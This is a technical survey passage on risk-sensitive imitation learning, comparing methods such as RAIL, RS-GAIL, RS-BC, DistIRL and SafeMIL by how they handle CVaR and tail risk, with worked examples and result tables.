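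For CartPole and Pendulum, Lacotte and colleagues trained the demonstrators with the CVaR policy gradient of Tamar and colleagues, which favors caution. But they do not report a risk-neutral policy for either task, so it is unclear how much caution the training produced. No imitator reached the demonstrator's CVaR on these tasks, so the results cannot show whether RS-GAIL would stop at that CVaR or go below it.

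The Hopper and Walker demonstrators were risk-neutral policies. Lacotte and colleagues added the cost noise afterwards to make these policies appear risk-averse, and they acknowledge that the rarely visited regions correspond only "a posteriori" to ones the demonstrator considers risky. The demonstrators therefore did not trade off mean against tail. There is also no reason to think they solve the constrained problem under the new cost, since those regions can yield a higher average reward.

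The ten best RS-GAIL policies closely matched the demonstrator's CVaR on both robots, with −5,595 against −5,590 on Hopper and −6,451 against −6,440 on Walker. This is weak evidence for the idea of matching, because Lacotte and colleagues selected those policies by their true CVaR, and because close imitation of a risk-neutral policy would give the same result even if the method ignored the tail.

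Neither group varied the demonstrator's attitude to risk within one task. A direct test would train two demonstrators on the same stochastic task, one to optimize the mean and the other to optimize CVaR, and confirm over many runs that their tails differ. Each imitation method would then train a separate learner on each demonstrator. If RS-GAIL preserves the demonstrator's attitude, its two learners should differ in CVaR by about as much as the demonstrators do. A third demonstrator, trained to accept a higher mean and a heavier tail, would show whether RAIL protects against recklessness.

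### Imposing caution or matching it

Imposing caution on the learner is most justified when the demonstrator does not suffer the consequences of failure or underestimates how likely it is. For example, a courier paid per delivery may drive fast enough to endanger pedestrians, and a learner that matched the courier's tail risk would endanger them too. Imposed caution also leaves a margin for the learner's own mistakes.

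RAIL can discourage risks that the demonstrator took deliberately. A surgeon may choose a dangerous operation because the patient would otherwise die. If the recordings include the patient's condition and the surgeon always operates when it is present, RAIL gives the learner no incentive to avoid the operation, because the alternative never appears in the demonstrations. If the condition is not recorded, the operation looks like a rare and arbitrary choice, and RAIL makes it rarer. Matching the demonstrator would keep the right frequency, but the learner still could not identify which patients need the operation. In this case, recording why the surgeon operated matters more than which method is used.

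Matching the demonstrator's tail risk makes sense when the demonstrator understands the risks better than the designer and has good reasons for accepting them. The designer then does not need to specify how much extra mean cost to accept for a lighter tail, although α and λ still affect training. But the learner also inherits any flaws in the demonstrator's tail and any chance variation in the recordings.

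Neither RS-GAIL nor RAIL is a good fit for a designer who trusts the demonstrator's skill but not its attitude to risk. RS-GAIL would copy that attitude, and RAIL would change it only where the discriminator's scores happen to follow the real cost. The simplest remedy may be to ask the demonstrator to repeat the task more carefully, since either method can then learn the safer behaviour from the data.

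## Matching the whole return distribution

Careful demonstrations help only if the learner can reproduce their distribution of returns. In September 2025, Lazzati and Metelli argued that RAIL and RS-GAIL cannot do this in general, because CVaR at one tail fraction captures little of a demonstrator's attitude to risk and Markov policies cannot express many risk-sensitive behaviours. Their alternative compares entire return distributions and trains policies whose actions can depend on the reward collected so far.

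### What CVaR at one level leaves out

The ten trajectories used earlier to explain CVaR had eight costs of 10, one of 40 and one of 100. Their mean is 22 and their CVaR at α = 0.2 is 70. A policy with eight costs of 10 and two of 70 has the same mean and the same CVaR at α = 0.2, but its worst cost is 70 instead of 100. At α = 0.1, the CVaR is 100 for the first set and 70 for the second, so comparing them only at α = 0.2 misses a potentially important difference.

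RS-GAIL is less vulnerable to this objection than the example suggests, because its discriminator compares means and CVaRs under many candidate costs, some of which may separate two policies that look alike under the real cost. The objection still applies, because each candidate is a sum of step costs, and the imitator of the two pooled drivers got a perfect score under all such costs even though its totals were distributed differently from the drivers'.

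### Why minimising CVaR takes memory

A policy that minimises expected cost can ignore the cost it has already accumulated, because that cost adds the same amount to the mean of every option. Accumulated cost can still change which option has the lowest CVaR, because it determines how close the run already is to the tail.

Suppose a task has two steps and no discounting. The first step costs 6 or 12 with equal probability. Both outcomes lead to the same second state, where the controller chooses between a guaranteed cost of 4 and a gamble that costs 0 with probability 0.8 and 10 with probability 0.2.

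| Policy in the second state | Mean total | CVaR, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the certain cost | 13 | 16 |
| Always the gamble | 11 | 14.8 |
| Gamble after 6, certain cost after 12 | 12 | 16 |
| Certain cost after 6, gamble after 12 | 12 | 14 |

The last policy has the lowest CVaR, but its actions depend on the first cost. A Markov policy can only mix the policies in the first two rows at random, and no such mixture has a CVaR below 14.8.

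The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula explains the choice. For a fixed threshold ν, minimising CVaR means minimising the expected excess over ν, and the best threshold here is 10. After a first cost of 6, the certain cost brings the total to exactly 10, so there is no excess, while the gamble has an expected excess of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. After a first cost of 12, the total is already 2 over the threshold. The certain cost raises the excess to 6, but the gamble's expected excess is only 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4.

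The policy needs the current state and the remaining budget, which is ν minus the costs so far. With discounting, it also divides the budget by γ after each step to keep it in the same units as future costs. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) credits this solution to Bäuerle and Ott, who added a running total to the state in 2011. With the right starting budget, a policy that uses only these two inputs can do as well as any policy that remembers the entire run. *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (2023) relies on this result. The policy does not need to randomise either, as *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

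Tracking the budget also lets one policy serve every α, because changing α changes only the starting budget. Tracking a risk level instead does not work as well. In a counterexample from *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, runs that start at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 reach the same state with the same risk level but need three different actions there.

Algorithms that use the larger state typically need more computation, as *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) points out. The excess over ν is also known only at the end of a run, which makes it harder to learn which actions caused it.

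In RAIL and RS-GAIL, the policy never receives the running total as an input.

### The matching objective

Lazzati and Metelli consider tasks with a fixed number of steps H, no discounting and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Let η_π be the learner's return distribution and η_E the demonstrator's. If the reward is known, the objective is

min over π: W(η_π, η_E),

where W is the Wasserstein distance. If the reward is unknown, the learner has to match the demonstrator under the worst candidate reward r:

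min over π, max over r: W(η_π under r, η_E under r).

If the learner's return distribution is within a distance of ε of the demonstrator's, their means differ by at most ε, their variances by at most 4Hε, and their CVaRs by at most ε/α, as given earlier. The learner therefore does not need to know which feature of the distribution the demonstrator cared about.

The objective also penalises a learner for being safer than the demonstrator. If the demonstrator is the robot described earlier, it falls in 5% of runs and loses 3,000 points each time. A learner that never falls but otherwise performs identically is at a distance of 0.05 × 3,000 = 150 from the demonstrator, while one that also falls equally often is at a distance of zero. Like RS-GAIL, the method suits a designer who trusts the demonstrator's attitude to risk.

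The choice of distance matters. Total variation, a common alternative, measures how much probability two distributions place on different values, even when those values are close. Theorem 3.1 of Lazzati and Metelli gives a task with S states and H steps in which every algorithm has an expected total variation error of at least 1/(2e), about 0.18, when given (S − 1)^(H−1) − 1 demonstrations. This holds even if the algorithm knows the reward and the dynamics. With 11 states and six steps, the formula gives 99,999 demonstrations.

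In the proof, the demonstrator chooses its last action based on the entire history. There are (S − 1)^(H−1) equally likely histories, and about 37% of them never appear in a data set of that size, so the learner must guess the last action for those. The reward puts each combination of step, state and action in its own decimal place, which gives every run a different total. Total variation treats two totals as completely different even if they differ only in a distant decimal place, whereas the Wasserstein distance treats them as nearly equal.

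### Adding accumulated reward to the state

Proposition 3.2 shows that a Markov policy can fail at this objective even in a three-step task. The demonstrator's last action compensates for an earlier reward, so the total reward is always 1. Every Markov policy is exactly 0.5 away from the demonstrator's return distribution, as in the two-step compensation example.

The remedy is to copy the demonstrator's average choice separately for each state s, step h and accumulated reward g:

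π(a | s, h, g) = P_E(s_h = s, a_h = a, G_h = g) / P_E(s_h = s, G_h = g),

where G_h is the reward collected before step h and P_E is the probability under the demonstrator. This is the division that recovers a Markov policy from its occupancy measure, applied to a larger state. Lazzati and Metelli prove by induction over steps that the resulting policy has exactly the demonstrator's return distribution. The demonstrator may remember other things too, but those do not affect the distribution of this total.

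With 50 states, five actions and five steps, there can be 250⁴, or about 3.9 billion, possible reward totals before the last step. The algorithms therefore round each step's reward to the nearest multiple of θ before adding it up. With θ = 0.05, this leaves only 81 possible totals.

Rounding changes each reward by at most θ/2 and a run's total by at most Hθ/2. The proof converts between real and rounded rewards twice, once for the learner and once for the demonstrator, so the total rounding error is at most Hθ. Halving θ halves this bound and roughly doubles the memory the policy needs.

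A small case shows when rounding does harm. Take the two-step compensation example, but let both rewards be 0 or 0.2, so that the demonstrator's total is always 0.2:

- With θ = 0.5, a reward of 0.2 rounds to 0 and the two beginnings look the same. The policy picks each second action half the time, and its totals are 0, 0.2 and 0.4 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The distance is 0.1, against a limit of Hθ = 1.
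- With θ = 0.25, a reward of 0.2 rounds to 0.25, which is still distinct from 0. The policy compensates correctly and the distance is zero, although the rounded reward is not exact.

For copying actions, then, θ only has to be fine enough to separate the histories that the demonstrator treats differently.

### RS-BC and RS-KT

Lazzati and Metelli turn this into two algorithms, neither of which uses a discriminator. RS-BC, or risk-sensitive behaviour cloning, needs only the demonstrations and the reward function:

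1. Round the rewards and compute the accumulated reward before each recorded step.
2. Count how often the demonstrator took each action in each combination of state, step and accumulated reward.
3. Convert the counts to probabilities, and choose at random in combinations that never occurred.

Suppose that 11 of 20 demonstrations of the small case began with a reward of 0 and nine began with 0.2. The demonstrator took the rewarded action in all 11 runs that began with 0 and in none of the other nine. With θ = 0.25, RS-BC distinguishes the two groups, so it copies the compensation exactly. Ordinary behavioural cloning would use only the action's overall frequency, 11 in 20 runs.

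RS-KT (risk-sensitive imitation with known transitions) also requires the environment's transition probabilities. It first builds a histogram of the demonstrator's rounded returns. Then it searches among policies that depend on the state, step and accumulated reward for the one whose return distribution is closest to that histogram. This search is a linear program because the return distribution is linear in the occupancy measure of the enlarged state.

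Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the following numbers of demonstrations are enough to keep the error at most ε with probability 1 − δ, where A is the number of actions.

| Algorithm | Sufficient demonstrations | If ε is a fixed share c of the largest return H |
|---|---|---|
| RS-BC | S H⁶ ln(1/δ) (A + ln(1/δ)) / ε³ | S H³ ln(1/δ) (A + ln(1/δ)) / c³ |
| RS-KT | H² ln(1/δ) / ε² | ln(1/δ) / c² |

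The amount of data RS-KT needs does not depend on the number of states or actions, because the algorithm only has to estimate the distribution of a single number, the return. For ordinary imitation without access to the environment, the best known bound is S A H³ ln(1/δ) / ε². Lazzati and Metelli suspect that RS-BC's extra factor of 1/ε is unavoidable but that its H⁶ factor may be too pessimistic. They do not prove lower bounds for either algorithm.

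RS-KT needs little data because it discards the demonstrator's actions. It uses the recordings only to compute total rewards, so it may learn different behavior that produces the same distribution. If two roads have the same distribution of rewards but one passes a school, RS-KT does not favor the demonstrator's road unless the reward reflects the difference. RS-BC, by contrast, copies the demonstrator's choices wherever it has data.

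### What the simulations found

Lazzati and Metelli tested the algorithms on 50 randomly generated tasks and demonstrators for each setting, with three data sets per task. They compared the algorithms with behavioural cloning (BC) and MIMIC-MD, which uses the known dynamics but still trains a Markov policy. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the demonstrator's return distribution. The demonstrators have memory and θ is 0.05 unless otherwise noted in the first column.

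| States, actions, steps | Demonstrations | RS-BC | RS-KT | BC | MIMIC-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 5 | 20 | 0.081 | 0.095 | 0.099 | 0.127 |
| 2, 2, 5 | 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| 2, 2, 5, with θ = 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.022 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| 2, 2, 20 | 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.041 | 0.151 | 0.150 |
| 50, 5, 5 | 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| 2, 2, 5, Markov demonstrator | 20 | 0.102 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.132 |
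| 2, 2, 5, Markov demonstrator | 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

In the smallest task, the Markov methods' error stops falling at about 0.068, however much data they receive. This is only 1.4% of the largest possible return of 5, but it could still allow a CVaR gap of up to 0.68 at α = 0.1. The simulation results do not include CVaR, so the actual gap is unknown.

Coarse rounding hurts RS-KT much more than RS-BC. If two actions have rewards of 0 and 0.2, both rewards round to 0 at θ = 0.5. RS-KT then treats the actions as equally good, while RS-BC still copies whichever one the demonstrator took. When every reward in the smallest task was an exact multiple of θ, both algorithms reached an error of 0.004.

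With a Markov demonstrator, behavioural cloning performs slightly better than RS-BC at every data set size. Memory is unnecessary in this case, and RS-BC spreads the same recordings over more combinations.

In theory, RS-KT should have a large advantage in large tasks, but the evidence is indirect. With 300 states, RS-BC's error stayed at about 0.17 from 20 to 10,000 demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli did not run RS-KT at that size because its linear program would have had over half a million variables. They measured only the error of RS-KT's histogram, which fell from 0.169 to 0.008, and argued that the policy's error would be at most twice the histogram's. That bound excludes rounding error, which could add as much as Hθ = 0.25.

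A more serious limitation is that the demonstrators had memory but no deliberate attitude to risk, because their actions depended on random weights applied to past states and actions. The simulations show that the algorithms can copy the effects of memory on the total return, but not how well they copy caution. The simulations also leave out RAIL and RS-GAIL.

### When the reward is unknown

RS-BC and RS-KT both need the demonstrator's reward, which GAIL was designed to work without. If the reward is one of d known candidates, Lazzati and Metelli show that a version of RS-KT needs at most 8H² ln(2d/δ)/ε² demonstrations. For an error of a tenth of the largest possible return and 95% confidence, this bound is about 4,800 demonstrations with ten candidates and 6,600 with a hundred. Storing the policy is harder because it has to track a separate total reward for each candidate, and three candidates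 with 100 rounded totals each can produce a million combinations.

When the reward is completely unknown, about S A H³ ln(1/δ)/ε² demonstrations suffice to estimate the demonstrator's return distribution under every reward at once, again up to constants and logarithmic factors. A policy that best matches all those estimates is within 2ε of the demonstrator under every reward. This result assumes known dynamics and a solver that can find such a policy, and Lazzati and Metelli leave open whether an efficient solver exists. The solver would have to search all policies with memory, because nobody knows in advance which running total of reward a policy should track.

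### How far the criticism reaches

The objection to Markov policies does not apply to RS-GAIL when the demonstrator is Markov. An exact match then reproduces the whole return distribution under any cost function, so the remaining problem is to approximate that match with limited data. In both groups' MuJoCo experiments, the demonstrators chose actions from the current state alone, so a lack of memory does not explain the learners' errors there.

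RAIL, by contrast, aims to reduce tail risk below the demonstrator's. The policy with the lowest CVaR may need memory even if the demonstrator has none, as in the example with the certain cost and the gamble. RAIL can still reduce tail risk with a Markov policy, but it may miss the policy with the lowest CVaR.

For a demonstrator with memory, an implementer can add the step number and the accumulated cost to the inputs of both the policy and the discriminator, provided the real cost or a good substitute is observable. A neural network can take the accumulated cost without rounding. An exact occupancy match on the enlarged state would reproduce the demonstrator's distribution of accumulated cost, even with plain GAIL. A CVaR term could still help when the match is only close. Lazzati and Metelli did not test this combination, but it is the most direct way to use their result in a large task.

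Tracking the running cost is less useful when the cost is unknown. The policy could track the running sum of discriminator scores instead, but it would have to keep relearning how to respond as the discriminator changed.

### Distributional methods for larger tasks

*RIZE* (Karimi and Ebadzadeh, 2025) scales to simulated robots by combining a distributional critic with a learned reward, and reports demonstrator-level results on Humanoid from three demonstrations. However, its policy maximises only the mean of the predicted return distribution, so the method is not designed to control or match the tail. Its main plots also show only the top 25% of episode returns, which excludes the low-return episodes that matter for tail risk.

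Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to the present problem. Their method, DistIRL, learns from recordings alone and treats the reward for each state-action pair as random. As in GAIL, two parts train against each other. The reward model looks for rewards under which the demonstrator's returns are at least as high as the learner's at every quantile, while the policy tries to raise its own returns. The reward model's loss is

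∫₀¹ (Q_π(v) − Q_E(v))₊ dv,

where Q_π(v) and Q_E(v) are the learner's and demonstrator's returns at quantile v. The Wasserstein distance counts gaps in both directions, whereas this loss counts only those where the learner is ahead. If the learner's two returns are 1 and 3 and the demonstrator's are both 2, the loss is 0.5 and the Wasserstein distance is 1.

The corresponding policy objective was intractable, so Wu and colleagues replaced it with a fixed risk measure (CVaR at α = 0.05 in the main experiments). The reward model still uses the whole distribution, but the policy again optimises one tail fraction that the designer chose. The policy also depends only on the current state, so both of Lazzati and Metelli's objections apply to it.

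The robot experiments used ten demonstrations from policies trained to optimise CVaR. In HalfCheetah, each step above a speed limit had a 10% chance of a 70-point penalty, and Hopper and Walker had similar penalties for leaning too far. The table shows mean returns over five seeds, where higher is better. ValueDICE is an earlier method that also learns from recordings alone but ignores risk.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
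|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 3,540 | 892 | 1,478 |
| DistIRL | 3,469 | 886 | 1,526 |
| Behavioural cloning | 2,828 | 346 | 1,321 |
| ValueDICE | 1,259 | 260 | 798 |

DistIRL's mean return is close to the demonstrator's on all three robots, but the mean is a poor guide to the worst runs. On HalfCheetah, Wu and colleagues also compared full return distributions and found that DistIRL matched the demonstrator's more closely than a Bayesian method that matches only the mean. They did not compare DistIRL with RAIL or RS-GAIL, and they left out GAIL because it has to act in the environment.

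The designer's choice of risk level affected the result. On HalfCheetah, the mean return was 3,540 with α = 0.05, 3,384 with α = 0.5, 2,851 with α = 0.9 and only 445 with a strongly risk-seeking measure. The method therefore works best when the designer has a rough idea of the demonstrator's attitude to risk, and Wu and colleagues list learning the risk measure from demonstrations as future work. The 3,540 figure needs checking, because it equals the demonstrator's score in the main results, where DistIRL scored 3,469 with the same α.

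Training from recordings alone also limits what DistIRL can learn about the tail. To estimate the learner's returns, it takes states from the demonstrations, samples the learner's actions there and adds up the predicted rewards, without observing where those actions would lead. If an unusual action would make the robot fall three steps later, but no demonstration contains such a fall, the estimated return distribution will not include it.

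## Adding safety information that demonstrations lack

GAIL, RAIL and RS-GAIL let the learner act during training, so unlike DistIRL they observe where unusual actions lead. The discriminator can mark the resulting states as unfamiliar. But if the demonstrations contain no failures, the discriminator cannot distinguish dangerous states from harmless ones that the demonstrator happened not to visit.

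Suppose every recorded driver stays in the correct lane of a two-way road, but during training the learner sometimes pulls into an empty lay-by or crosses into the oncoming lane. As with the untravelled roads in the earlier example, the best discriminator outputs D = 1 in both places, so the step cost is 0 in both. No choice of α or λ makes the step cost higher in front of a lorry than in the lay-by.

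Safety information that demonstrations lack can come from recordings of bad behaviour or from limits that an engineer specifies. Two recent methods use these sources, but they are not adversarial imitation methods because they don't train a discriminator to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's.

### Learning a cost from unsafe runs

*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) starts with a small set of "non-preferred" trajectories, which do the task well but break safety constraints, and a larger unlabelled set of both safe and unsafe runs. For driving, the first set might contain runs with red-light violations, and the second might contain ordinary traffic recordings with some of the same violations. Neither set includes step costs or rewards.

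A label on a whole run does not show which step was dangerous, and an unlabelled run may be just as bad as a labelled one. SafeMIL therefore compares groups of runs, called bags, an approach known as multiple instance learning. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw one bag of K non-preferred trajectories and one bag of K unlabelled trajectories.
2. Use a network ĉ(s, a), with outputs between 0 and 1, to compute each trajectory's discounted cost, and average these costs over each bag to get the scores S_N and S_U.
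3. Adjust ĉ to lower the loss −log[exp(S_N) / (exp(S_N) + exp(S_U))], which is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.31 when the non-preferred bag is ahead by 1.
4. Update the policy by weighted behavioural cloning on the unlabelled runs.

If a share p of the unlabelled runs is safe, a bag of K unlabelled runs contains at least one safe run with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 5%, this is 56% with K = 16 and 99.9% with K = 128, the size used in the main experiments. Burnwal and colleagues conclude that the non-preferred bag has the higher true cost with the same probability, but they assume that all non-preferred runs have about the same cost. If some labelled runs are minor speeding offences and some unlabelled runs are serious crashes, the unlabelled bag can have the higher cost. The network can also learn the wrong cause. For example, if every labelled accident happened at night, it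 may assign a high cost to darkness.

In step 4, the weight of a trajectory is

w(τ) = exp(−Ĉ(τ)/β),

where Ĉ(τ) is its learned discounted cost and β is 0.5 in the experiments. A run with a learned cost 1 higher than another's gets only 14% of its weight. To save computation, the experiments train the cost network on excerpts of five or ten steps instead of full runs. Some excerpts from unsafe runs are harmless, but averaging over a large bag reduces their effect.

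SafeMIL never runs the learner in the environment during training. The learned cost only determines which recordings to copy, so it does not correct a policy that drifts into states outside the data.

### SafeMIL's results in the tail

The experiments cover six simulated tasks. In three of them, the Walker, Swimmer and Ant robots should move fast without breaking a speed limit. In the other three, a small robot circles close to a boundary (Circle2), visits a series of goals (Goal1) or presses buttons (Button1) while avoiding hazards. Each task has 50 non-preferred and 200 unlabelled trajectories.

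Burnwal and colleagues compare SafeMIL with four baselines. One is behavioural cloning on all unlabelled runs. SafeDICE estimates how often a safe policy would visit each state-action pair, then clones the data using weights based on those estimates. DWBC-NU weights the data with a classifier trained to separate non-preferred from unlabelled pairs, and T-REX-WBC uses a reward model trained to prefer the unlabelled runs.

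CVaR is used only in evaluation, not in training. The table gives CVaR at α = 0.2, measured with the simulator's true safety cost. A value of zero corresponds to the average cost of a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs, and lower is better. The ranges are 95% intervals over five seeds.

| Task | Behavioural cloning | Best of the four baselines | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 61 ± 23 | 29 ± 17 (SafeDICE) | 7 ± 7 |
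| Swimmer | 222 ± 85 | 181 ± 37 (T-REX-WBC) | 56 ± 9 |
| Ant | 128 ± 18 | 99 ± 30 (T-REX-WBC) | 5 ± 3 |
| Circle2 | 227 ± 10 | 28 ± 6 (T-REX-WBC) | 107 ± 18 |
| Goal1 | 49 ± 6 | 49 ± 6 (behavioural cloning) | 41 ± 7 |
| Button1 | 85 ± 35 | 65 ± 12 (T-REX-WBC) | 97 ± 21 |

SafeMIL clearly has the lightest tail on the three speed-limited robots. On Goal1, its lead over ordinary cloning is within the uncertainty. T-REX-WBC does much better than SafeMIL on Circle2. On Button1, SafeMIL has the highest CVaR of all five methods. Its mean cost there is 10 below the reference policy's, but its worst fifth of runs average 97 above it, so the mean is a misleading measure of safety on that task.

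Burnwal and colleagues also plot CVaR at α = 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, but don't tabulate the values. They report the same pattern at every level, with SafeMIL ahead on the speed-limited robots and "competitive" in navigation. They evaluate each policy over 50 runs, so the tail contains 25 runs at α = 0.5 and only five at α = 0.1. Their main claim, a median improvement of 3.7 times over the best baseline, is based on mean costs. It also includes Button1, where the costs compared are negative and their ratio has no useful meaning.

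The data make the problem easier than it would be in practice. The non-preferred runs come from the quarter of each data set with the highest costs and the safe runs from the quarter with the lowest, so neither group includes runs from the middle half. On Walker, the mean cost is 325 for the non-preferred runs and 12 for the safe runs.

### How much the labels must cover

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran's later method, *OSIL* (2026), drops this division and uses unlabelled runs with any level of cost. It also learns a cost from non-preferred runs, but adds a critic that predicts the learned cost of the rest of the run. The policy's loss combines cloning with this prediction, so it can discourage a costly action directly instead of only giving the run less weight. On the same six tasks, OSIL's safety was close to that of a method trained with the true rewards and costs, including in CVaR at α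 = 0.2. However, its underlying constraint is on the mean cost, and the baselines do not include SafeMIL.

The OSIL experiments show that this approach depends strongly on its labels. On Circle2, safety worsened as the number of non-preferred runs fell from 50 to five, and as the share of mislabelled runs rose from zero to 50%. When the labelled set also included runs that merely did the task badly, no method learned a safe policy on either task tested. Labels should therefore mark only unsafe behaviour. Burnwal and colleagues also warn that the learner may not avoid a danger missing from the labelled data. In the driving example, recordings of red-light violations would not help the learner distinguish the oncoming lane from the lay-by.

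They also compare the learned cost of each run with its true cost, much like the ranking test suggested earlier for RAIL's discriminator score. The two costs agreed well on Walker, Ant and Circle2, but only partly on Swimmer, Goal1 and Button1.

### Writing the hazard as a CVaR constraint

If engineers already know the hazard, they can specify it without examples. Let Z be the distance by which a vehicle crosses a safety limit, with negative values inside the limit. The constraint CVaR_α(Z) ≤ 0 requires Z to average at most zero over the worst fraction α of outcomes, so at most a fraction α of all outcomes can be outside the limit.

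CVaR also accounts for how far outcomes exceed the limit. With 100 equally likely outcomes and α = 0.05, it averages the worst five. If one outcome is 0.3 over the limit and the next four are each 0.1 inside it, CVaR is (0.3 − 0.4)/5 = −0.02 and the constraint holds. If the first outcome were 1.0 over instead, CVaR would be 0.12 and the constraint would fail, although the violation rate would still be 1%.

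In *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026) build such a constraint into imitation learning for systems with a known linear model, such as a drone near steady flight. The real system differs from the model because of unknown forces and random noise. An adaptive controller, L1-DRAC, estimates the unknown forces while the system runs and counteracts them. Under suitable conditions, it keeps the distribution of real states within a fixed 2-Wasserstein distance of the model's. This distance is the square root of the average squared movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. A radius ρ_L covers both this difference and the random noise.

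The training loss is

robust imitation loss + λ Σ_k Σ_j max(0, Z_kj).

The first term compares the learner's actions, and how quickly they change with the state, to the demonstrator's. It makes both comparisons under the worst distribution of states within ρ_L of each recorded state. The demonstrator's actions at those nearby states are unknown, so the method extrapolates them from the derivatives of the demonstrator's policy. These are available when the demonstrator is a computer controller, but not when a person supplied the recordings.

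The second term penalises violations of safety limit j at the step after recorded state k. For a limit of the form c_j · x ≤ d_j,

Z_kj = c_j · z_k − d_j + ‖c_j‖ ρ_L / √(δ_s/n),

where z_k is the next state that the model predicts under the learner's action, n is the number of limits, and δ_s is the allowed chance of breaking any of them. The last part is a safety margin. It equals the largest increase in CVaR at tail fraction δ_s/n that a shift of size ρ_L can cause. The factor is 1/√α here, rather than the 1/α of the earlier Wasserstein bounds, because the 2-Wasserstein distance penalises long movements more heavily.

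With two limits, ρ_L = 0.02 and δ_s = 0.1, the margin is about 0.09. If the limit is at 0.8, the predicted position must stay below about 0.71. The penalty is zero within that bound, so training can focus on imitation. RAIL's tail term, by contrast, keeps pushing tail risk down however low it already is.

### What the penalty guarantees

For motion planning, *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026) converts a limit on the worst-case collision probability into an equivalent CVaR constraint under the nominal distribution, which is the distribution the model predicts. A plan that meets this constraint keeps the collision probability at any given time at or below the chosen level for every distribution within the assumed distance of the nominal one.

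Aboudonia and Hovakimyan use a penalty instead, so training can result in some violation if the rest of the loss improves enough, as with RS-GAIL's fixed λ. Their theorem shows only that the robust imitation loss reduces to the ordinary one when there is no uncertainty. The safety term also covers only the next step from states the demonstrator visited, but the learner may reach other states.

Even a constraint that held at every step would give only a weak limit for a whole run. With δ_s = 0.1 and 150 steps, the per-step limits add up to far more than 1, so they do not rule out a violation in every run. Keeping the sum at 0.1 would require δ_s = 0.00067, which raises the margin in the example from 0.09 to about 1.1.

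The choice of ρ_L is another weak point. The adaptive controller's bound depends on the learned policy, but training the policy requires the bound, so Aboudonia and Hovakimyan choose ρ_L empirically. If it is too small, the real system can fall outside the set of distributions that the penalty covers. *Distributionally Robust Adaptive Iterative Covariance Steering for Small-Body Proximity Operations* (2026) instead takes the radius from the controller when planning spacecraft movements near bodies such as asteroids.

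In the only experiment, a simulated drone learns from ten demonstrations to fly a circle of radius 0.8. The safety limits are x ≤ 0.8 and y ≤ 0.8, so the demonstrator's path touches both. The ordinary imitator entered the unsafe region with and without disturbances, and adding the adaptive controller did not prevent this. The full method left the circle near the limits and followed it closely elsewhere. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan show these results in plots, without giving violation rates, and do not compare the method with GAIL, RAIL or RS-GAIL.

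### Choosing a method

| | RAIL | RS-GAIL | SafeMIL | Distributionally robust and safe imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data or knowledge needed | Demonstrations | Complete demonstrations, with enough runs to estimate their tail | Some runs labelled unsafe and many unlabelled runs | Demonstrator's actions and their derivatives, a system model, safety limits and an uncertainty radius |
| Whose tail it controls | The learner's, in discriminator scores | The learner's relative to the demonstrator's, in discriminator scores | Nobody's directly; CVaR is only an evaluation measure | The learner's, in distance beyond the limits one step ahead |
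| Must interact with the environment in training | Yes | Yes | No | No, but it needs the model |
| Guarantee for the trained policy | None on real cost | None on real cost | None on cost or failure rate | None, because the constraint is only a penalty |
| Most suitable when | A simulator is available and the designer wants rare behaviour to become rarer | A simulator is available and the demonstrator's attitude to risk is worth keeping | Trial runs are too dangerous and recordings of failures exist | Engineers know the hazards and can model the system well |

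If the demonstrator's real reward is known, the learner can also match the demonstrator's return distribution, but this adds no information about failures the demonstrator never had.

A designer with both a simulator and recordings of failures could keep GAIL's imitation term but compute RAIL's CVaR penalty on SafeMIL's learned cost instead of the discriminator's score. The penalty would then target known hazards, and the ranking of a given set of runs would no longer depend on the discriminator. None of these papers tests this combination. The learner could exploit errors in the learned cost by moving into states that the recordings do not cover, so the designer would still need to count real failures in the simulator.
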